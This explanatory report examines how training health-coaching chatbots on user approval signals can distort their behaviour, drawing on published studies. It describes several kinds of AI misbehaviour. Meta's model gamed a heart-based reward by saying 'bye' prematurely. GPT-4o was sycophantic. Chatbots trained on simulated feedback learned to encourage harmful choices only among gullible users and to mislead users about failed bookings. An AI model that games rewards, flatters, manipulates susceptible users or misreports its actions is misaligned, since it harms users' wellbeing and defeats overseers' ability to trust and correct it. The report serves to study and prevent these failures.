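Rewarding continued conversation might not push Dana's coach towards easing, because the reply that asked about Thursday contained three questions, which invite an answer, while the easing reply more or less closed the subject. But a question that kept her typing without helping with her walks would get the same reward.

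### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta tried a different signal on its general assistant, Meta AI, where users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already liked the assistant may have been more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

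The researchers trained a logistic reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies chosen so that 10% had one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, all of which weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3. The predicted chance of a heart had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Unlike Chai, Meta changed the language model's parameters, with a KL penalty to limit the change.

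| Version | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The figures for hearts come from a live test with at least a million messages per version. The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128, and it came with a one-sixth drop in the aggressive version's helpfulness score. That version also became more cheerful in tone and began saying goodbye at odd moments, as in one conversation where a user kept typing gibberish and the replies kept repeating "bye".

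The goodbyes are a clear example of the covariance rule. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot exploited it by ending conversations before the user had finished. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for raising a reward without doing what its designers wanted.

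Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The questions were mostly offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the result does not show that a coach would stop asking about missed walks. But asking what would help on a bad Thursday also keeps a conversation going, and training on a signal that people give when they leave could easily make such questions rarer.

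Hearts and continuation therefore conflict on at least one point, since rewarding hearts favours closing a conversation and rewarding continuation favours prolonging it. Neither was chosen to serve a health goal. Meta gave such signals a smaller role for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only to help pick good replies as training examples, and they describe using user signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

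### Effects that arrive weeks later

During training, the reward model immediately scores new replies to old messages such as Dana's. Dana never reads those replies, so nobody can observe what she would have done after reading them. In the invented example, swapping the 35% and the 50% would not change the trained coach, because the formula has no term for week twelve.

A company could wait twelve weeks and use the outcome as the label, but it would then have to work out which replies contributed to it. The invented example avoided this problem by letting one reply make the whole difference. At ten replies a week, the company would have 120 replies to Dana and one outcome. If the 15-point difference between easing and holding builds up evenly over those replies, each one changes her chance of still walking by an eighth of a percentage point. By the usual statistical standards, a randomised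 trial would need about 2.4 million people per group to detect the effect of one reply, but only about 170 per group to compare a coach that eased throughout with one that held throughout.

Replies also affect later ratings. If the coach cuts Dana's goal to one walk, she will probably manage it, feel pleased and give a thumbs-up to the congratulations that follow. Training that scores each reply separately treats this as a second success, although both thumbs-up came from lowering the goal.

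Han and colleagues found that their reward models could predict several immediate signals well, but they warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. Product schedules also make it hard to wait for long-term results. Meta's live tests of new models for its AI characters lasted seven days each. The company went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks, including seven that it tested only internally before the public launch. At that pace, it would have replaced a coach twice by the time twelve-week results were available.

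## Two research coaches that used user signals as rewards

Few makers of health coaches publish the reward they use, and the two clearest cases are small academic projects. VITA, a wellbeing robot from the University of Cambridge, learned while people talked to it, from a reward that combined how pleased they looked with how long they spoke. A web-based coach from the Stevens Institute of Technology had a reward based partly on star ratings, and its developers used that reward only to compare rules for running the coach. Neither team retrained a language model. The main studies had 17 and 7 participants, and neither reward included anything people did for their health after the conversation.

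### How VITA chose what to say

*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a 90-centimetre humanoid robot that leads exercises from positive psychology, such as recalling something from the past week to be grateful for. After each answer, the robot can summarise what the person said, ask a follow-up question, or ask for another example. A small model trained by reinforcement learning chooses which to do, and an OpenAI language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then writes the sentence. The small model receives the current exercise, the length of the person's speech and silences, the robot's previous actions, and a guess at whether the conversation has become awkward, but no information about what the person said.

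Its reward after each turn was:

reward = facial valence + speech duration

Facial valence is image-recognition software's estimate of how positive an expression is, here compared with the person's usual expression. The team put speech duration on a similar relative scale, so the reward can be negative. They chose speech duration because a human coach they had filmed seemed to use how much the client had shared as a cue for what to do next. VITA's learning component was instead trained to elicit longer answers.

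The generic version learned from 5.5 hours of video of that coach with five researchers from the team's lab, and then stayed fixed. The adaptive version started from the generic one and kept learning during sessions, separately for each person. In a pilot, four people each tried a fully scripted robot and one of the two learning versions. They liked the learning versions better than the scripted one. The reward tended to rise over four sessions with the adaptive version and showed no consistent trend with the generic one, but different people tried each version.

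The main study used only the adaptive version. Seventeen employees of the technology company Cambridge Consultants met the robot for about ten minutes a week over four weeks. With eight turns per session, the model had about 32 choices per person to learn from. The average reward was −2.80 in week two, −3.16 in week three and −0.06 in week four, and the team attributes the rise to people speaking for longer. They report the rise as statistically significant at a threshold of p = 0.0125, corrected for multiple comparisons. But with 17 people, their test statistics give p-values of about 0.03, which is above that threshold.

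The employees also scored higher on four of the six parts of a wellbeing questionnaire. The median for purpose in life, for example, rose from 7 to 14. These changes are large, but there was no control group, so they could come from the exercises themselves or from a quiet ten minutes away from work. They are even weaker evidence that the learning component helped.

### Nervous laughter and useful silence

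An earlier study at the same company suggests that people may talk more to a robot simply because they get used to it. *Longitudinal Evolution of Coachees’ Behavioural Responses to Interaction Ruptures* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed four weekly sessions of similar exercises with robots that followed a fixed script and could not learn. The median amount of speech more than doubled between the first and fourth weeks, and rose by about a fifth between the second and fourth. VITA's reward might therefore have risen even if its model had learned nothing. In interviews, some of VITA's users said that they were the ones adapting, including one who had changed the way she spoke.

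Facial expressions are also hard to interpret. In the scripted study, the researchers noticed that laughter was "more often an expression of being uncomfortable" than of enjoyment, and the associated muscle movements became weaker as people grew more at ease. A reward for positive expressions could count nervous laughter as a success.

People found the scripted robot's last exercise, on optimism about the future, the hardest. During it they were silent for longer and touched their faces more, which the researchers took as possible signs of reflection. VITA's reward does not increase for thoughtful silence, but its designers had replaced this exercise anyway because people found it so difficult.

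If a robot with this reward asked Dana about Thursday's walk, she might look unhappy and give a short, honest answer, so the question would score badly. If she instead talked for three minutes about her awful day at work, that might score well even if she left without a plan. VITA could not have cut her goal, because none of its three actions involves goals. At worst, it could learn to ask for another happy memory when staying with a difficult one would have been better.

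### A larger trial of learning from ratings

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that had the comparison VITA lacked. For four weeks, 54 people, mostly young adults at a university, received a daily message about exercise from one of five systems, chosen at random each day. Two of the systems used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that gradually favours the options that earn more reward while still testing the others. Its only reward was the user's rating of the message from 1 to 5. The bandit chose among four kinds of message, and in one of the two systems GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the text.

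| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random choice, fixed text | 2.62 |
| Bandit's choice, fixed text | 2.76 |
| Language model's choice and text | 3.79 |
| Language model's choice and text, with past messages and ratings | 3.89 |
| Bandit's choice, language model's text | 3.79 |

Learning from ratings made no detectable difference, but having a language model write the text added about a point. Length may explain some of that gain, since the fixed messages were much shorter. Users rated messages about the benefits of walking at 3.74 and messages about the harms of inactivity at 2.93. Given enough ratings, a bandit would send fewer messages about harms, whether or not those messages got people walking.

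The trial could not tell whether they did, because it did not use step counts as an outcome. Among the 28 people who completed surveys before and after, Song and colleagues found no clear change in motivation to exercise. (*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, by Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025), describes a chatbot whose bandit was rewarded with sleep scores from a ring instead.)

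*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that without a bandit, the language model chose the popular benefits message 60 to 70% of the time. So a system can narrow what it offers without any training on ratings. Over the four weeks, the bandit spread its choices more evenly, and people said in interviews that they had discovered approaches they would not have picked for themselves.

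### The Stevens coach and its reward

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, built a coach on the language model Qwen3. Users upload their Apple Health data, and the coach can analyse it with code, search the web or send reminders by email. Seven students used it over several days and could give each reply one to five stars. They rated 280 of 350 turns. The reward for a turn was:

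reward = α × user rating + β × tool success + γ × engagement

Tool success is +1 if the tool worked, −1 if it failed and 0 if the coach did not use one. "Engagement" here is a small score for a prompt, clear and well-structured reply, and has nothing to do with whether the user kept talking. The weights depended on health literacy, which a questionnaire measured as people's confidence in finding and using health information online:

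| User's health literacy | User rating (α) | Tool success (β) | Engagement (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Ratings enter the formula as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below average. Suppose the coach draws a correct chart, the user rates it one standard deviation below average, and engagement is zero. The reward for this chart is −0.4 if the user has low literacy and +0.2 if the user has high literacy.

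Replies that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for those that did not. Even when the tool worked, the average was only 4.08. The tools themselves may not have lowered the ratings, because the coach may have used them for harder questions, and slow replies also got lower ratings. Over a conversation, the average fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. Tools probably don't explain this decline, since the coach used them in only 26% of those late turns, down from a peak of 70% earlier.

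### Scoring a rule that nobody has used

Ozolcer and Bae used offline policy evaluation to estimate how the coach would have scored if it had never used tools, always used them, or followed one of two rules for when to use them. This method uses logged conversations and gives more weight to turns in which the coach did what the approach being tested would have required.

Suppose the coach used a tool in a quarter of turns of a certain kind. Under an always-use-tools rule, it would use one in all of them, so each logged turn with a tool counts four times and each turn without one counts zero times. In general, the weight w is the probability of the coach's action under the new rule divided by its probability under the old behaviour. Ozolcer and Bae had not recorded the old probabilities, so they estimated them from the same logs.

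For tool success and engagement, they used self-normalised inverse propensity scoring (SNIPS), which is a weighted average:

estimate = sum of (w × reward) / sum of w

Two turns with weights of 4 and 2 and rewards of +1 and −1 would give (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

For user ratings, they used augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts with a model's prediction of how users would rate replies under the new rule, then corrects the prediction using the model's errors on real ratings:

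estimate = average of [predicted rating under new rule + (m / p) × w × (real rating − predicted rating of actual reply)]

If the model tends to predict higher ratings than users give, the second part lowers the estimate. With enough data, the estimate is about right if either the predicted ratings or the estimated probabilities are accurate.

The m / p term corrects for missing ratings. The value of m is 1 for a rated turn and 0 for an unrated one, which leaves only the prediction. The value of p is the estimated chance that a user would rate such a turn. If users rate half of the turns of some kind, p is 0.5 and the error on each rated one counts double. This works only if the logs contain whatever made people skip the rating. If Dana stops rating because a question about Thursday annoyed her, and nothing in the logs reflects her annoyance, the correction won't account for it.

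Both methods evaluate one turn at a time. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the methods do not give an unbiased estimate of a rule's value over a long conversation, let alone over twelve weeks of walking.

### How always using tools came out on top

| Rule | Tool success + engagement, unweighted (SNIPS) | User rating, z-score (AIPW) | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
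| Always use tools | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Use tools on simple triggers | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Same triggers, adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using tools scored best on the weighted total, even though never using them scored best on both separate measures. Much of this is due to the weights. A reply without a tool scores zero for tool success, so the 0.328 for never using tools comes entirely from engagement, which counts for only a fifth of the total. If tools under the always-use rule succeeded about 81% of the time, roughly the rate in the logs, that rule would score about 0.62 for tool success and about −0.39 for engagement.

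Applying the weights to these averages gives a rough total for each rule. With the low-literacy weights, never using tools scores slightly higher than always using them (−0.31 versus −0.35). With the high-literacy weights, always using them scores higher (0.04 versus −0.12).

These rough totals are well below the published ones. Ozolcer and Bae warn that their columns do not add up, because the total combines SNIPS and AIPW estimates of separately weighted rewards. The choice of estimator therefore also affects the size of the lead. On the AIPW estimate of user ratings alone, the four rules are practically tied. That estimate is odd, though. It puts every rule about 0.6 standard deviations below zero, which is normally the average for z-scores, yet real replies without tools had above-average ratings.

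The interval for the winning total only just excludes zero and overlaps all the others. It comes from resampling the 23 sessions rather than the seven students, so it probably understates how much the result depends on who took part.

### Who would have lost out

Average satisfaction hardly differed between never and always using tools (−0.623 and −0.654). But Ozolcer and Bae also divided the students by health literacy and by self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can handle difficulties, and the estimates for these groups varied widely:

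| Literacy and self-efficacy | Change in tool success + engagement | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| High literacy, high self-efficacy | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low literacy, high self-efficacy | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Going from never using tools to always using them reduced satisfaction in three of the four groups, including by 1.436 standard deviations among users with low literacy and high self-efficacy. That group had given the highest median rating in the actual conversations, 4.5 stars, so a company looking for unhappy users would have had little reason to check on them before making the change.

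The seven students were split into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member, and the fall of 1.436 could reflect one or two people's preferences. It is better evidence that an average can hide such harm than that people with low health literacy and high self-efficacy dislike tools. Ozolcer and Bae recommend reporting results for every group, and suggest giving ratings more weight and tools less for these users. Their existing weights cannot do this because they depend only on literacy, not self-efficacy.

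## What training on user approval does to a model

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training reward. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become too agreeable. No one has documented this effect in a health coach, so the evidence comes from general chatbots and laboratory experiments.

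### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could tell from early use that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the withdrawn model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

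In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes was the extra reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

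OpenAI missed the problem in testing. Its automated evaluations mostly looked good, but none of those it ran before releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal it had just added to the reward. A model trained to collect thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. A coaching company could easily make the same mistake by evaluating its model with the satisfaction ratings it used for training.

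OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users like the new version. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. At least one later practice fits these promises. According to Tom's Guide, the contractors who score ChatGPT's replies have instructions to flag excessive flattery.

It is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs votes. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with the votes left out. Another reward had been restraining the model, and a health coach trained on ratings alone would not have that restraint.

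### Tone, beliefs and plans

The word "sycophantic" covers several behaviours, and a coach could show one without the others. Suppose Dana writes that work was awful, that a twenty-minute walk is too short to do any good anyway, and that she wants to drop to one walk a week. The coach might respond with:

- Warm tone: "That sounds like a rotten day."
- Agreement with a belief: "You're right, twenty minutes won't do much."
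- Approval of a plan: "One walk a week sounds perfect."

A friendly coach can still correct the mistake about twenty minutes and ask what happened on Thursday, and a curt coach can approve the new plan without question. Approval of plans matters most for coaching, because the plan determines what Dana will try to do next week. It is also the hardest of the three to test, because there is no answer key for how many walks are right for Dana.

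### What raters reward

Training on thumbs votes will push a model towards agreement only if people tend to reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. A person had chosen the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those features to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. People also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

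In another experiment, crowdworkers compared replies to a user who had stated a common misconception. They usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Dana would be judging replies to her own mistake, which the crowdworkers were not.

People have good reason to reward agreement when the user is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it, across three datasets. HH-RLHF, the source of the 15,000 pairs, contains choices by crowdworkers playing the part of users. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users on replies to their own messages, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table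 gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
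| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in all three datasets the two replies most commonly agreed with the user equally. The preference was often largest where the user was right. It was also stronger when the user's message seemed less open to disagreement.

The largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena voters, who strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims. This fits the suspicion that people go easier on replies that agree with what they wrote themselves. It is only weak evidence, because the datasets contain different conversations and HH-RLHF has the largest gap overall. Dana's original remark that two walks a week may be too many falls under unverifiable claims about one's own actions, where two datasets favour agreement and one slightly disfavours it.

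When people ask for personal advice, raters may care more about tone than about agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 such requests. The preferred replies validated the user's emotions more and used more indirect language, but the two sets did not clearly differ in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. In Dana's case, accepting the framing would mean assuming that the goal is what needs to change.

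These measures would work poorly as penalties when training a coach. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT* counts any acknowledgement of feelings as validation, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. A developer who penalised all such replies would train a coach not to mention Dana's awful day. Automated judges also make simpler mistakes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives examples in which they counted sympathy for another person in the story as validation of the user.

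### From ratings to behaviour

Training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high reward, so even a mild preference for agreement could grow, though it could also shrink if the reward favours truthfulness more. Sharma and colleagues found both effects in their study of the preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 draft replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant began to repeat users' mistakes more often and to slant its feedback more towards what users said they liked. It already did both before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

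Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a reward model that hardly added to sycophancy. They asked chatbots to comment on poems, sometimes mentioning that the user liked or disliked the poem. Starling-LM, a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, was more positive than when it wasn't told the user's opinion 70% of the time if the user liked the poem, and 7% of the time if the user disliked it. OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling-LM was trained from, was almost as biased. The bias fell when they used Starling's reward model to pick the best of several OpenChat drafts, but rose when they used a different reward model, UltraRM.

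Two differences between the reward models might explain this. Starling's reward model learned only from preferences generated by a language model, while UltraRM's training data included human choices. Starling's was also about half the size, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have been too weak to learn to favour sycophancy. They did not test the two explanations separately. If the human choices made the difference, Starling's result offers little reassurance to a coaching company whose ratings all come from users judging the replies they received.

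Replacing users with an AI judge does not guarantee that a model will avoid sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge that scored replies against a written rubric. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude write one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy in either. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed when it should not have in 39.9% of replies under the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9% under those that emphasised their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from a third of a percentage point at step 10.

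Supportiveness had the largest gap, at six points. Its rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". A coaching company could easily write such a rubric with good intentions. Values chosen at random had no consistent effect, so the content of the rubric seems to matter more than the use of an AI judge.

### Warmth without ratings

Making a coach friendlier can also make it more agreeable, even if the company collects no ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

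| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 |
| User says they feel sad | 11.9 |
| User suggests a wrong answer | 11.0 |
| User suggests a wrong answer and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

On medical questions without added context, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals'. Further training alone does not explain the difference. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt rewrites of the same replies, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Nearly all the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem. Prompting a model to be warmer had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

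This experiment probably applies to coaches better than most do, because users send coaching apps messages like "Work was awful" and ask them some medical questions. But the warm rewrites contained validating language as well as empathy and informal phrasing, so the result does not prove that kind words alone cause errors. The result also concerns beliefs more than plans, because the main tests used questions with known answers, though Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models affirm people too readily when giving personal advice.

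Meta's live test of training on hearts used real user ratings but mainly documented a change in tone. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they report no scores for agreement with users' mistaken beliefs or approval of their plans. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A talk with a health coach about a missed walk has more in common with these uses than with a request for a recipe.

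### Approval of plans

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing approval of plans. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. Their training method works with single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. After each round of conversations, they retrained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then used the retrained chatbot in the next round.

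In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as misusing drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. At first it almost never supported them, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. In another setting, users were undecided about doing something such as smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Training also increased harmful behaviour in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

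Training on approval can therefore teach a model to endorse bad plans when users reward it for doing so. The researchers had set up these users to reward it, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Letting Dana drop a walk is far less harmful than encouraging drug misuse, but general safety training is less likely to prevent it, and fewer users would object.

Ratings from real users offer some indirect support. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They flagged those in which Claude risked distorting the user's beliefs, or made moral judgements or personal decisions on the user's behalf. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but the share was well below average where users had clearly acted on such help, for instance by sending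 a message Claude had written.

The researchers often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising and don't show that people rate advice more accurately once they have tried it. Making a decision for someone is also different from approving a decision they have already made.

In the same study, a finished preference model showed less of this bias than the raw votes did. The researchers generated 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or confirm a doubtful belief. For each prompt, they used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among 32 replies. This selection barely changed the rate of unwanted replies. As with GPT-4o before its update, other parts of the training may have offset what users' votes would have encouraged.

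Researchers have therefore tested models' approval of ordinary plans much less than their agreement with false beliefs. None of these experiments trained a model on real users' ratings and then measured whether it accepted a health goal that was too easy, so the size of the effect in a health coach is unknown.

### When only a few users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot can learn to encourage harmful behaviour even if most users don't reward it for doing so. They changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the text for everyone else implied that they could make their own decisions. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with the rest.

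A model can learn to give harmful replies only to susceptible users because it reads each user's background and can adapt its reply. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they rate harmful replies 0.9 on average and good replies 0.3 (invented numbers). Switching all susceptible users to harmful replies would raise the average rating across all users by only 0.012, which a company would be unlikely to notice. But whenever a susceptible user writes, the harmful reply earns 0.6 more on average than the good one.

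This chatbot scored the same as the untrained one on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, but this helped little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it also taught the chatbot a different harmful behavior. When the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking tool failed, it learned to talk users out of booking instead of telling them that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter.

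A coach that remembers past conversations would have many clues about each user. If one user tends to want reassurance after a missed walk, training on ratings might make the coach more lenient with her while it stayed demanding with others. Results from a small model and simulated users are a weak basis for predicting how often this would happen, but they are a good reason to test a coach separately on the people most likely to reward leniency.

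### What a profile adds

Information about the user can also increase agreement without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added text.

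Health coaches depend on this kind of information, but the same stored notes that let a coach ask Dana about Thursday might make it more inclined to accept that two walks are too many. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The profiles in the experiment described invented people, and none of the tests was about keeping to an exercise plan. A note that Dana had agreed to walk on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and why, might have a different effect, because the model could compare Friday's message with her earlier agreement and reasons.

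## How warmth, challenge and accountability sustain behaviour

Research on human coaching and counselling gives little reason to choose between a warm coach and a demanding one. Pressure seems to do more harm than high expectations, and a coach can apply pressure while sounding friendly. But most of the measurements come from alcohol and drug counselling, and much of what psychologists believe about keeping up exercise is still theory.

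### From a coach's skill to a client's words

Motivational interviewing (MI) is based on the assumption that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. A counsellor's questions and reflections should lead the client to voice more arguments for change (change talk) relative to arguments against it (sustain talk), which should make the client more likely to act. If the coach asks Dana about sleeping better after Tuesday's walk, she may give her own reasons for walking, and giving them may lead her to go out next Thursday.

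Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants to test each link. In these studies, coders counted what counsellors and clients said in recorded sessions, and researchers later checked the clients' behaviour, usually a risky one such as drinking. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

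| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of MI moves and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Number of MI moves and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice, and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| MI moves as a share of the counsellor's moves, and change talk as a share of all talk for or against change | 0.11 |
| Amount of change talk and later risky behaviour | −0.01 |
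| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Change talk as a share of all talk for or against change, and later risky behaviour | −0.16 |

The two largest correlations partly reflect session length, because longer sessions contain more of everything. Correlations based on shares avoid this problem and are much smaller. If both links were causal, and skill worked only through the balance of talk, the correlation between skill and later behaviour would be about 0.11 × 0.16, or less than 0.02. Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in these sessions than the theory covers.

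Change talk on its own did not predict outcomes, while sustain talk (talk against change) predicted worse ones. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, a study from Goa in India, also found that sustain talk mattered more than change talk for later drinking. So Dana's remark that two walks may be too much could be a better guide to her later behaviour than her more hopeful remark about sleep. But Magill and colleagues advise against avoiding sustain talk, because good MI brings out both sides of a person's ambivalence and then helps to resolve it.

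These studies are only indirect evidence about Dana's walks. About 85% of the samples concerned alcohol or other drugs, and the one study listed as a physical activity study had 27 people. Nearly all the researchers coded only the first or second session, so we can learn little from the results about a coach who checks in every week.

### Why arguing for change tends to backfire

An ambivalent person already knows the arguments on both sides. If the coach tells Dana that two walks a week is the least she should be doing, her obvious reply is to explain why she can't. According to the review *Behavior change*, advice that ignores ambivalence can also feel like an attack on a person's freedom to choose, and often leads people not to comply.

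The meta-analysis fits this account, since confrontation and warnings were associated with more sustain talk, which was linked to worse outcomes. But the clients' resistance could also have led to the arguing, because counsellors are more likely to argue with a client who is already resisting. The counsellors in these trials had also been trained not to argue and rarely did, so there is little data on arguing.

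*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* examines what heart patients said immediately after each coach statement in 109 sessions. When the coach reflected something the patient had said in favour of quitting, change talk (speech in favour of quitting) followed 76% of the time. When the coach asked about or reflected the wish to carry on smoking, sustain talk (speech in favour of smoking) followed 58% of the time.

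Some of this is just people staying on the subject, but it still suggests a problem with the reply that told Dana resting was the right call. She may defend her reasons for skipping the walk if the coach argues with them, but she may also expand on them if the coach agrees. A question about Tuesday gives her something else to talk about.

### Being answerable to someone

Accountability is supposed to affect what Dana does when nobody is coaching her, such as deciding on Thursday evening whether to walk. In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) sought to explain why people stick with online health programmes better when a human coach supports them. They found little useful theory in clinical research and drew mostly on organisational psychology. They argue that people keep going when they expect to account for themselves to someone they see as trustworthy, well-meaning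 and expert.

Timing matters in this model. If Dana first learns on Friday that she has to explain what happened on Thursday, she will probably focus on justifying herself. If she agreed to the conversation beforehand, she is more likely to think ahead about what might get in her way.

Mohr and colleagues report fairly consistent findings that people do more of a behaviour when they are held accountable for the behaviour itself, and do worse and feel more distressed when they are held accountable for its results. A coach should therefore ask Dana whether she walked, which she controls, and avoid holding her to a weight or a fitness score.

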